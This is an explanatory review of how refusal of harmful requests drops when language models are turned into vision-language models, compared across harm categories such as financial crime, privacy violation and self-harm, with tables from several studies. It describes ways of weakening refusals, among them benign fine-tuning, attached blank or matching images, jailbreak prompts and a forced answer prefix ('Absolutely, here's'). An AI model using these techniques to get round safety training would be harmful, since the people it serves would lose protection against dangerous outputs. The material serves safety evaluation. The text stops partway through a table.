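# How refusal loss in vision-language models differs across categories of harmful requests

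## What is refusal loss, and how is it measured for one kind of harm?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes text, with or without images, and answers in text. Developers usually build one from a text-only language model that has already learned to decline harmful requests. The converted model often declines fewer of these requests, and refusal loss is the size of that drop. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests. Many benchmarks sort their requests into harm categories such as fraud, hate speech or privacy violation, and the drop differs between categories. One proposed explanation is that a model loses the most refusal in the categories its original safety training covered least. Testing this explanation requires a careful definition of what counts as a loss.

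### From language model to vision-language model

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder, trained beforehand on pictures, turns an image into a list of numerical features. A small connecting layer converts those features into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model, called the backbone, processes the converted image together with the user's text and writes the answer.

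Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA this way, and much later work follows their method. Their encoder was CLIP, their backbone was Vicuna, and their connecting layer was a single matrix W. The backbone receives H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's features for an image and H is a sequence of "visual tokens" with the same number of dimensions as the backbone's word representations. The first stage of training froze the encoder and backbone and trained W on 595,000 captioned images. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, trained both W and the backbone on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. This stage is more relevant to refusal loss because it changes the same weights that hold the backbone's safety training, using examples that have nothing to do with refusing.

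Newer models use newer components. *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) keeps the LLaVA layout but uses the SigLIP encoder, a two-layer connector and Qwen2.5-7B-instruct as the backbone. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that some developers update every weight in the backbone, while others use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

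This before-and-after comparison works less well for some recent models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates "adapted" models, in which developers attach an encoder to a finished language model, from natively multimodal ones. The adapted group includes Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and the native group includes Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B. For a native model, it is unclear which earlier text-only model, if any, should serve as the backbone, so there may be no earlier model to compare it with.

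### Where the backbone learned to refuse

Vision-language models get their refusals from text safety training, which follows general training on large amounts of text. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) describes one version. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behavior, along with safe answers for the model to imitate. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, the developers switched to preference training. Annotators compared several answers to a prompt and picked the safest, and the developers trained a second model to predict those choices and used its scores to train the language model. In the last step, context distillation, the model answered prompts that began with an instruction to be safe, then was trained to give the same answers without the instruction. In one example from the report, the model was asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars. It wrote a plea from a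 robbed traveler before preference training and declined the request afterward.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse: plain supervised examples, examples that include reasoning about why a request is unsafe, and preference optimization. They found that, across different architectures, the choice of method changes how a model computes refusal internally. Refusal may therefore be easier to disrupt in one backbone than in another with the same refusal rate.

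Safety training is organized at least partly by topic. The Llama 2 annotators, for example, worked from a list of risk categories. Here, "training coverage" means the share of the training material that concerned a given category.

### Refusals, harmful answers and judges

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged harmful. In this field, "attack" covers plainly worded harmful questions as well as attempts to trick the model. The two rates often don't add up to 100%.

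In a hypothetical test of 100 requests about fraud, a model declines 40, gives real help with 35, and answers the other 25 by rambling about the colors in the attached picture. Its refusal rate is 40% and its attack success rate is 35%. The rambling answers are harmless, but they count as neither refusals nor successful attacks.

Some models give safe answers without refusing. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced the refusal rate as a second measure in *MM-SafetyBench* after finding that some models misread the image or described it instead of answering. IDEFICS stayed safe largely by producing irrelevant text. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) labeled answers by hand as refusal, neutral, harmful or not applicable. A neutral answer to a question about screening job applicants by race might give advice on preventing discrimination.

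In other studies, the two rates sum to 100% by definition. Zong and colleagues, for example, counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. Under that rule, the rambling model above has an attack success rate of 60% instead of 35%.

Under a newer style of safety training, the absence of a refusal is even weaker evidence of harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a safe, high-level answer where older models would have refused outright. The training reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer gets no reward and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. A model trained this way can refuse less than its predecessor without being more dangerous, so its refusal rate has to be read alongside its attack success rate.

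Both rates depend on a judge, which is the model, rule or person that sorts the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the average of J over the test prompts. Researchers want to know the verdict of an ideal judge who applies the intended definition of harm without error, but J only approximates it. On this account, two attack success rates are comparable when they estimate the same kind of quantity and both estimates are accurate.

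The second condition is hard to meet. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. The sample leans toward hard cases because it contains only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and most came from deliberate attacks rather than plain requests. Two of the findings still matter for refusal loss. Judges' accuracy varied with the topic, so one category can look worse than another because its answers are harder to judge. Accuracy also varied with the model under test, so a judge's errors may not cancel when researchers subtract a vision-language model's score from its backbone's.

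### Splitting the loss in two

Three refusal rates, all for the same requests in one harm category, show where a loss arises:

- B, the backbone's rate when it gets the request as text
- T, the vision-language model's rate when it gets the same text and no image
- I, the vision-language model's rate when it gets the same text with an image

The total loss is B − I. Subtracting T and adding it back gives

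B − I = (B − T) + (T − I)

The first bracket (B − T) is the loss from the changed weights. The input is the same for both rates, so the difference comes from what training on images did to the model. The second bracket (T − I) is the loss from the image, because the weights are the same and only the presence of an image differs. If B is 80%, T is 65% and I is 40% (invented figures), the total loss is 40 points, of which 15 come from the changed weights and 25 from the image. Attack success rates rise when refusal is lost, so the order of subtraction is reversed for them.

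Published studies often measure only two of the three. Zong and colleagues measured B and T by giving the same text, without images, to Vicuna-7B and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vision-language model built on it. On XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, the attack success rate was 9.5% for Vicuna and 26.5% for LLaVA, so the weight part is 17 points.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) measured T and I in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. On a set of 1,110 malicious questions paired with harmless pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 1.91% of the time without the picture and 61.53% with it. They call the 1.91% the result of the "backbone", but it comes from LLaVA with the image left out, after visual instruction tuning had already changed its weights. The gap of almost 60 points is therefore entirely the image part of the loss, and Vicuna's own rate on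 those questions remains unknown. Since "text-only baseline" can mean either B or T, a loss figure means little without knowing which model produced the baseline. Zong's 17 points also can't be meaningfully added to these 60, because the questions and judges are different even though the model is the same.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues measured B and something close to I. They compared three backbones with their vision-language models, which always received an image, either a relevant one or a plain white one. The white image was meant to stand in for pure text, but it does so poorly, at least for LLaVA. In the 2024 study just described, 56.87% of answers were still unsafe when a blank image replaced the harmless pictures, compared with 1.91% without an image. Comparing a backbone with a vision-language model given a blank image therefore measures the total loss without separating its two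 parts.

The image part can also be negative, meaning that an image makes the model refuse more. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank image to unchanged harmful requests. Harmful answers rose from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B, an open model, and fell from 18% to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Li and colleagues also found effects in both directions among smaller models. With a harmful image, refusal of harmful questions fell from 90.7% to 76.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and rose from 85.6% to 95.6% on Qwen3-VL-2B. The image part also depends on the kind of image used. With a harmless photograph, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.9% of the questions, almost exactly its rate without any image.

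### Points lost and share lost

For one harm category, let B be the backbone's refusal rate and V the vision-language model's, with or without an image as long as one says which. Then

absolute loss = B − V

relative loss = (B − V) / B

Absolute loss is measured in percentage points, so a user can read it as how many more requests out of a hundred now get past refusal. Relative loss is the share of the backbone's refusal rate that has been lost, and it suits questions about how well training survives. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) similarly uses relative degradation to compare six vision-language models with their backbones on text skills such as following instructions.

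The choice can change which category looks worst. Both categories in this table are invented.

| Invented category | Backbone refuses | Vision-language model refuses | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 85 points | 94% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 83% |
| B, falling further | 30% | 1% | 29 points | 97% |

When both categories fall to 5%, A has the larger loss on both measures. The gap is 60 points for absolute loss and 11 for relative loss. If two categories end at the same rate above zero, the one that started higher has lost more on both measures. If A stays at 5% but B drops below about 1.7%, B has the larger relative loss because it keeps a smaller fraction of its original refusal rate. Even at 1%, B's absolute loss is still far smaller than A's. Low starting rates like B's occur in real results, and they make relative loss sensitive to a few answers.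 In a test of 100 requests, the difference between 5% and 1% is four answers. If the backbone refused nothing, relative loss is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

A high attack success rate does not by itself show refusal loss. In the MM-SafetyBench tests without images, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 95.35% of questions about government decisions and 5.25% of questions about illegal activity. The 95.35% rate shows a weakness, but it is a loss only if Vicuna did better on the same questions, and the published comparison doesn't include Vicuna. Liu, Zhu and colleagues suspect that Vicuna's safety training was inadequate on political and professional topics. If so, there was little refusal to lose in that category.

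### Drawing the borders of a harm category

MM-SafetyBench has 13 categories: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography, political lobbying, privacy violation, legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation and government decisions. It has no separate category for self-harm. The VLGuard dataset of Zong and colleagues has four main categories (privacy, risky behavior, deception and hateful speech) with nine subcategories. The Llama 2 annotators used three broad categories, one of which grouped self-harm with defamation and discrimination, while another covered medical, financial and legal advice. A result for "fraud" on one benchmark may therefore correspond to only part of "deception" on another, and matching either to a category of safety training requires judgment.

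Categories within a single benchmark can also have different scoring rules. In MM-SafetyBench, an answer about illegal activity is unsafe if it contains harmful content, while an answer on a political topic is unsafe if the model expresses an opinion. For health, legal and financial questions, a safe answer must state that the model lacks professional certification and warn of the risks, so sensible medical advice without a disclaimer counts as a successful attack. The categories also range in size from 44 questions on malware to 167 on financial advice, so one malware answer changes that category's rate by more than two percentage points.

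## Which harms are refused less after training on images, even when no image is shown?

When a language model is trained on images and then tested on text alone, refusals appear to drop most for requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. This pattern comes from one set of 2023 experiments. Several other studies measured the same part of the loss (B − T, the part due to changed weights) but pooled all kinds of harm. Two more studies reported results by category but found little or no loss in most of the models they tested.

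### The category pattern in Llama 2

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning makes a safety-trained model less safe. In one run, they followed the way developers make a vision-language model, joining Llama-2-7b-Chat to a CLIP image encoder and training it for one pass through LLaVA-Instruct, the image conversations used to train the original LLaVA. They updated all the backbone's weights and used the official recommended settings for fine-tuning Llama 2.

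The test has 330 written instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories taken from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. GPT-4 scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. That rate rose from 0% before the training to 18.8% afterward, or about 62 answers, and the average score rose from 1.05 to 1.95.

Training on text reduced refusals nearly as much. The same backbone's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after one pass through Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after one pass through Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Images may therefore contribute little to this part of the loss.

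Qi and colleagues ran five harmless fine-tunings: Llama 2 on Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly. In all five, including the LLaVA-Instruct run, safety was weaker for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories. The category results are charts of average scores, so they are better evidence that these four categories are weaker than of how the four rank or how many percentage points of refusal each lost.

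LLaVA did poorly on political topics in MM-SafetyBench, but there was no baseline from Vicuna, the language model it was built on, so it is unclear whether training on images was the cause. Before Llama 2 was trained on LLaVA-Instruct, none of its answers in any category received the top harm score, so its weakness on political campaigning afterward looks like a real loss of refusals.

Qi and colleagues argue that the pattern isn't random noise because it recurs across models and datasets. The repetition does make an accident of training unlikely, but every run used the same 30 instructions per category, so any quirk in those instructions would recur too. If the malware requests happened to sound more innocent than the hate speech requests, refusals of malware requests would seem easier to weaken in every run. The samples are also small. If a model gave nine harmful answers out of 30 in one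 category and four out of 30 in another, the rates would differ by 17 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The 18.8% figure also comes from a single training recipe. In further runs on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the models more harmful, while extra passes through the data did not reliably do so. Qi and colleagues suggest that uneven safety data or uneven pretraining text may explain the differences between categories, but they did not test either explanation.

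### Losses in released models

Qi and colleagues built their vision-language model for the experiment, while Zong and colleagues tested models that other developers had released, also on text alone. Zong and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of 500 plainly harmful instructions, and the unsafe questions from XSTest. XSTest pairs dangerous questions with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to shoot a person and how to shoot a photo.

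They scored the answers with their list of refusal phrases and again with Llama-Guard, a model that labels an answer safe or unsafe. The table gives attack success rates for the backbone first, then for the vision-language model.

| Backbone and vision-language model | Requests | Judged by refusal phrases | Judged by Llama-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | AdvBench | 3.3% → 6.5% | 2.5% → 6.9% |
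| Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | XSTest | 9.5% → 26.5% | 1.5% → 11.0% |
| Vicuna-13B, LLaVA-1.5-13B | AdvBench | 0.4% → 2.1% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| Vicuna-13B, LLaVA-1.5-13B | XSTest | 5.5% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MiniGPT-v2 | AdvBench | 0.0% → 19.0% | 2.1% → 12.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MiniGPT-v2 | XSTest | 3.0% → 16.5% | 2.0% → 6.5% |

Both 7B pairs show a loss under either judge, but in the 13B pair the loss nearly vanishes when Llama-Guard is the judge. The larger LLaVA may have stopped using refusal phrases but still given harmless answers, or Llama-Guard may have missed some of the harm. In one example from Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote a fake product review to manipulate sales when asked, and Llama-Guard classified it as safe. A judge that misses such cases would understate losses in fraud and deception more than in, say, violence.

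The 13B model's refusals had also become easier to override, and testing only plain requests would have missed most of this damage. When the researchers told each model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's", the attack success rate was 49.8% for Vicuna-13B and 74.2% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, measured by checking the answers for refusal phrases. With Llama-Guard as the judge, the rates were 65.4% and 82.1%.

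Zong and colleagues pooled these results, so they cannot be broken down by type of harm. In *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) also pooled their results, across 100 harmful behaviors. They ran the same text attacks on language models and on the vision-language models built from them, and concluded that training on images weakens the language models' safeguards.

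Pantazopoulos and colleagues sorted their questions into eight prohibited scenarios, with five questions in each. They compared three vision-language models, each with its underlying language model: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat-7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat-7B. They asked each question plainly and then with four jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to trick a model out of refusing. All three vision-language models gave more harmful answers than the language models they were built on. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers more often than Vicuna-13B, by 6 percentage points on plain questions (two or three answers out of 40) and by 27.5 points with the jailbreak prompts.

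The results were pooled across scenarios, and five questions per scenario are too few to support a claim about any one of them. A single answer moves a scenario's rate by 20 percentage points. Even if all five questions flipped from refusal to a harmful answer, the change would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because five coin tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen, or about 6% of the time. The jailbreak prompts don't solve this, since they only add more answers to the same five questions.

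### A general shift toward answering

The models in Zong's comparison also refused fewer harmless questions. On XSTest's 250 safe questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 17.2 points less often than Vicuna-7B, about the same as its 17-point drop on the unsafe ones. For the other two pairs, the drop was larger on the safe questions than on the unsafe ones, at 10 points versus 4.5 for the 13B models and 20.4 versus 13.5 for MiniGPT-v2. Training on images seems to have made these models refuse fewer questions that sound dangerous, whether or not they are.

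One reason models refuse less after training on images is that the tuning data contain almost no refusals. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* that nearly every example in visual instruction tuning follows the user's request in as much detail as possible. They fine-tuned LLaVA models again on a mix of VLGuard's safety examples and ordinary ones, and varied what the safety examples contained. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 75.5% of XSTest's unsafe questions before this training and 96.5% after training on the full safety examples. It refused 99% when the researchers replaced every carefully reasoned refusal with one stock sentence, and 93% when they replaced the harmful images with unrelated harmless ones.

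The share of refusals in the mix mattered more than their quality. Without the ordinary examples, refusals made up about two thirds of the data, and the 7B model refused 99% of unsafe questions but answered only 52% of safe ones, down from 92%. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on images hides a model's tendency to refuse but doesn't erase it. Quick recovery is weak evidence for this by itself, since a model might be learning to refuse from scratch. A further experiment supports their conclusion. Teaching LLaVA models to refuse some harmless medical questions also made them safer, although those examples contained nothing about harm.

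A general shift can still affect some categories more than others. If a model was already close to answering requests about fraud, a small shift would be enough to make it answer those requests but not others. None of these experiments tested this.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that refusals may also be unusually easy to overwrite, though they studied only text models. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests opened with the same few words. Models learned a fixed refusal as fast as an arbitrary fixed sentence, which suggests that they were memorizing a string largely regardless of the request.

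The researchers then trained some models on stock refusals and others on varied answers that explain the harm in each request, before fine-tuning them all on harmless data. After this fine-tuning, Mistral-7B's share of answers without serious harm fell from 76% to 14% with stock refusals and from 89% to 30% with varied answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 51% to 25% and from 71% to 41%. The varied answers didn't prevent the decline, but they left both models safer at the end. They also reduced the relative loss in both models, although Qwen's absolute loss was slightly larger, at 30 points against 26.

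### Two studies that found almost no loss

*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found no loss in one of the same pairs. Without an image, the attack success rate was 26.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 28.9% for Vicuna-7B. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found average changes of about one point in three other pairs. Both papers concluded that a backbone's safeguards on text largely survive training on images.

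The results conflict less than those conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-v2, which is built on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its attack success rate on text was 8.7%, compared with 0.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat itself. Three studies that used different requests and judges therefore found that Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses less after training on images. Their results differ for Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

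The choice of judge does not explain that disagreement. Li and colleagues used a model that detects harmful content, whereas Zong's main results rely on refusal phrases. But the loss Zong reports remains under Llama-Guard, which also looks for harm. It shrinks from 17 points to 9.5 on XSTest and grows slightly on AdvBench.

The choice of test requests explains more. The large loss for LLaVA-1.5-7B appears only on XSTest. On AdvBench's blunt instructions, the model did only 3 or 4 points worse than its backbone, and on Li's instructions it did about 3 points better. Neither gap is strong evidence about the weights, because Li found a similar gap for MiniGPT-4, whose developers left the backbone's weights frozen. Its attack success rate on text was 2.7 points above Llama-2-7B-Chat's, so something other than the weights, perhaps the wording wrapped around each request, must have caused that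 difference.

Other evidence fits this account. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) reports that several vision-language models gave nearly 100% harmless answers to malicious questions once the researchers removed the images. The paper has no results for the backbones, but no backbone can score above 100%, so training on images can have lowered the score on those questions by only a few points. Similarly, Liu, Shang and colleagues measured 1.91% unsafe answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B without images, so training on images can have raised the unsafe rate on their questions by at most 1.91 points, whatever Vicuna's rate was.

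Xu's result is harder to compare with the rest because the task was different. The researchers generated captions for pictures of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, then gave the models the captions as text and told them to describe the toxic content. Describing a caption about a cigarette is much milder than explaining how to commit fraud, and a model can stop refusing one while still refusing the other.

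The baselines are also a problem. Xu and colleagues compared InstructBLIP with Vicuna v1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-7B-Chat. But Tu and colleagues list an earlier Vicuna as the backbone of InstructBLIP, and plain Qwen-7B, not the chat version, as the backbone of Qwen-VL-Chat. If that list is right, two of Xu's three pairs compare related models rather than the same model before and after training on images. The Qwen pair in Pantazopoulos's study has the same problem.

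Blank images can explain only one of the reported losses, the one Pantazopoulos and colleagues found, because they always attached an image, even if it was blank. Zong and colleagues showed their models no image, and Qi's test instructions were text. Li and colleagues found that a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 26.1% to 54.1%. Much of the loss that Pantazopoulos and colleagues observed may therefore come from the presence of an image rather than from changed weights.

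The studies also disagree about whether changing more of the backbone does more damage, and there is little evidence that it does for text-only refusal. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats the link as established, and Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but Li's main evidence comes from tests with harmful images. On text, their two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B were almost identical, at 26.1% with every weight updated and 26.7% with LoRA. Zong and colleagues found LoRA worse on XSTest, where its attack success rate, judged by refusal phrases, was 31%, against 26.5% for full training. They suspect that LoRA picks up the few harmful examples in the tuning data more readily.

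### Newer models

All the vision-language models in these comparisons date from 2023 or early 2024. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a newer backbone with its vision-language version on text requests by harm category. Recent work usually doesn't include results for the backbone. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-NeXT refused 83.5% of XSTest's unsafe questions when built on Llama-3-8B and 58.5% when built on Mistral-7B. They tested neither backbone, so the lower figure could mean that training removed many refusals or that Mistral-7B refused few questions to begin with. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that refusal fell by 31.6% on average when four open models received harmful requests with images instead of as text. Both conditions used the finished models, so the comparison doesn't measure any refusal lost when training changed the weights.

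## Which harms lose the most refusal compared with the backbone?

When a harmful request comes with a matching picture, vision-language models tend to lose the most refusal on financial crime and the least on self-harm, compared with the language models they were built from. This comes from a 2024 experiment on six models, four of which fit the pattern. In all six, refusal fell more for privacy violation and violence than for self-harm, both in percentage points and as a share of the language model's refusal rate. A second study compared seven kinds of content, but its models refused so few of the images that the losses can't be ranked.

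### Five harm categories in six models

In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li and colleagues tested 750 harmful requests, 150 in each of five categories: violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. Financial crime also covers theft and property crime, and violence also covers incitement and helping someone else commit a crime. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 50 keywords for each category and three requests for each keyword, with instructions to avoid giveaway words such as "illegal". For each keyword, they took five pictures from Google and used CLIP to pick the one closest in meaning.

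The backbone received each request as text, and the vision-language model received the same text in three settings: with no image, with a blank image and with the matching picture. The text always contained the whole request, so the model never needed the picture to understand it. Beaver-dam-7B, a model trained on human ratings of answers in these categories, marked each answer harmful or harmless.

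The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from the backbone, then from the vision-language model given the matching picture, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | Animal abuse | Financial crime | Privacy violation | Self-harm | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, all weights trained | 17.3 → 54.0 (+36.7) | 46.0 → 77.3 (+31.3) | 34.7 → 82.7 (+48.0) | 12.0 → 46.7 (+34.7) | 34.7 → 80.0 (+45.3) |
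| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA | 17.3 → 48.7 (+31.3) | 46.0 → 71.3 (+25.3) | 34.7 → 74.7 (+40.0) | 12.0 → 43.3 (+31.3) | 34.7 → 76.0 (+41.3) |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0 → 37.3 (+37.3) | 0.0 → 60.7 (+60.7) | 0.0 → 50.0 (+50.0) | 0.0 → 27.3 (+27.3) | 0.7 → 44.0 (+43.3) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.0 → 28.7 (+28.7) | 0.0 → 35.3 (+35.3) | 0.0 → 18.7 (+18.7) | 0.0 → 9.3 (+9.3) | 0.7 → 25.3 (+24.7) |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 1.7 → 19.3 (+17.6) | 13.8 → 52.0 (+38.2) | 12.1 → 45.3 (+33.3) | 1.2 → 6.7 (+5.5) | 8.7 → 30.0 (+21.3) |
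| GPT-4V | 0.0 → 2.0 (+2.0) | 2.0 → 14.0 (+12.0) | 2.7 → 14.0 (+11.3) | 0.0 → 0.0 (0.0) | 0.7 → 6.0 (+5.3) |

Harmful answers rose most for financial crime and least for self-harm in both MiniGPT models, Gemini Pro Vision and GPT-4V. In the two LLaVA versions, they rose most for privacy violation and violence, and least for financial crime.

The six tests are not all independent, because the four open models share two backbones. Both LLaVA models were built on Vicuna-7B, and both MiniGPT models on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Financial crime ranks first in refusal loss for one backbone and last for the other.

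For the two commercial models, Li and colleagues presumed that GPT-4 was the backbone of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro the backbone of Gemini Pro Vision, but they give no training method for either model. Their figures therefore compare related products that may differ in more than the ability to read images. Gemini Pro's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 150, so some answers are probably missing. Gemini Pro Vision gave no harmful answers to the 750 requests without an image, which may reflect how the service handled text-only input more than the model's ability to refuse.

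MiniGPT-v2 and MiniGPT-4 share the same backbone, which gave almost no harmful answers. Refusal fell 12.7 points more for privacy violation than for animal abuse in MiniGPT-v2, but 10 points less in MiniGPT-4. Both gaps are slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The backbone's text safety training therefore can't determine the whole order of harms by itself, since it was identical in both models.

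### Which gaps are larger than chance

With 150 requests per category, a single percentage near the middle of the scale has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A gap between two losses is less certain because it combines four such percentages. If p is the share of harmful answers in each of the four, the approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(sum of p(1 − p) / 150)

For privacy violation and financial crime in LLaVA-1.5, the four terms add up to 0.793, which gives a margin of 14.3 points. The actual gap is 16.7 points. The next table applies the same formula to two comparisons in every model. A negative gap means financial crime lost less refusal.

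| Model | Financial crime minus self-harm | Margin | Financial crime minus privacy violation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, all weights trained | −3.3 | 14.1 | −16.7 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA | −6.0 | 14.3 | −14.7 | 14.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 33.3 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 16.7 | 9.9 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 32.7 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4V | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 8.6 |

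In the four models where financial crime lost the most refusal, its lead over self-harm is well outside the margin. Its lead over privacy violation is much less certain. That lead is clear only in MiniGPT-4, and in GPT-4V it is a single answer.

For LLaVA-1.5, most of the order could be noise. Among the ten pairs of categories, only the gap between privacy violation and financial crime exceeds its margin, and it does so narrowly. With ten comparisons, that is weak evidence of a real difference.

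The margins are approximate. They could be too wide because both models in a pair received the same requests, which usually makes the measured change between them more precise than the formula assumes. They could also be too narrow because each keyword produced three requests, and a model that answers one request about forgery, for example, will probably answer the other two. If all three always had the same outcome, each category would contain only 50 independent requests and the margins would grow by about 70%. Even then, the gap between financial crime and self-harm would exceed its margin in all four models.

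The judge, Beaver-dam-7B, is another possible source of error. Li and colleagues had three people rate a set of LLaVA-1.5's answers, and their rates of harmful answers were within 3.4 points of the judge's in every category. But those answers came from a later experiment in which 83% to 95% were harmful, so they can't show how often the judge labels harmless answers as harmful, and harmless answers make up most of the backbones' output. The comparison also used overall rates rather than individual answers, so opposite mistakes could cancel out.

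### Points lost and share lost

Financial crime comes last in LLaVA-1.5 partly because Vicuna had less to lose there. It already gave harmful answers to 46% of the financial requests as text, which left only 54 points to fall. For self-harm it had 88. Relative loss takes this into account. Since the judge looked for harm and not for refusals, the thing lost here is the share of harmless answers. If h is the share of harmful answers,

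relative loss = (h of the vision-language model − h of the backbone) / (100% − h of the backbone)

For financial crime in LLaVA-1.5, that is 31.3 / 54.0, or 58%. For self-harm it is 34.7 / 88.0, or 39%.

| Model | Animal abuse | Financial crime | Privacy violation | Self-harm | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, all weights trained | 44% | 58% | 73% | 39% | 69% |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA | 38% | 47% | 61% | 36% | 63% |
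| MiniGPT-v2 | 37% | 61% | 50% | 27% | 44% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29% | 35% | 19% | 9% | 25% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 18% | 44% | 38% | 6% | 23% |
| GPT-4V | 2% | 12% | 12% | 0% | 5% |

By this measure, financial crime moves from last place to third in both LLaVA versions. Self-harm loses the least refusal in all six models, though in the LLaVAs it is too close to animal abuse to tell the two apart. The backbones of the other four models gave few harmful answers, so the two measures almost match and the order stays the same, except for a near tie between financial crime and privacy violation in GPT-4V.

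The LLaVA figures also allow a rough test of whether refusal weakened evenly across categories, with the largest losses where the backbone was already close to answering. An even shift can be expressed as multiplying the odds of a harmful answer (the share of harmful answers divided by the share of harmless ones) by the same factor in every category. The table compares the harmful answers Li and colleagues found with those predicted if the move from the backbone to the vision-language model with a picture multiplied these odds by 6.2.

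| Category | LLaVA-1.5, predicted | LLaVA-1.5, found | Gemini Pro Vision, predicted | Gemini Pro Vision, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal abuse | 57% | 54% | 10% | 19% |
| Financial crime | 84% | 77% | 50% | 52% |
| Privacy violation | 77% | 83% | 46% | 45% |
| Self-harm | 46% | 47% | 7% | 7% |
| Violence | 77% | 80% | 37% | 30% |

Multiplying the odds of a harmful answer by a single factor across all categories reproduces most of the pattern in two unrelated models, and chance could account for the remaining differences. In Gemini Pro Vision, refusal fell by seven times as many points for financial crime as for self-harm, yet the odds of a harmful answer rose by a similar factor in both. The difference in points may therefore come mostly from the two categories' starting refusal rates, not from a particular weakening of refusals about financial crime.

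This fit is only suggestive, because the factor of 6.2 was chosen to match the data, there are only five categories per model, and the presumed backbone may be the wrong starting point for Gemini Pro Vision. The MiniGPT results can't test the idea at all, because their backbone gave no harmful answers in four of the five categories, and multiplying zero odds by any factor still gives zero. Llama-2-7B-Chat may have been closer to answering about financial crime than about self-harm, but a test on which it refuses everything wouldn't show the difference.

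### How much the picture itself matters

The four settings split LLaVA-1.5's refusal loss into steps. The table gives the change in harmful answers at each step, in points.

| Step | Animal abuse | Financial crime | Privacy violation | Self-harm | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From backbone to vision-language model, text only | +4.7 | −6.0 | −6.7 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
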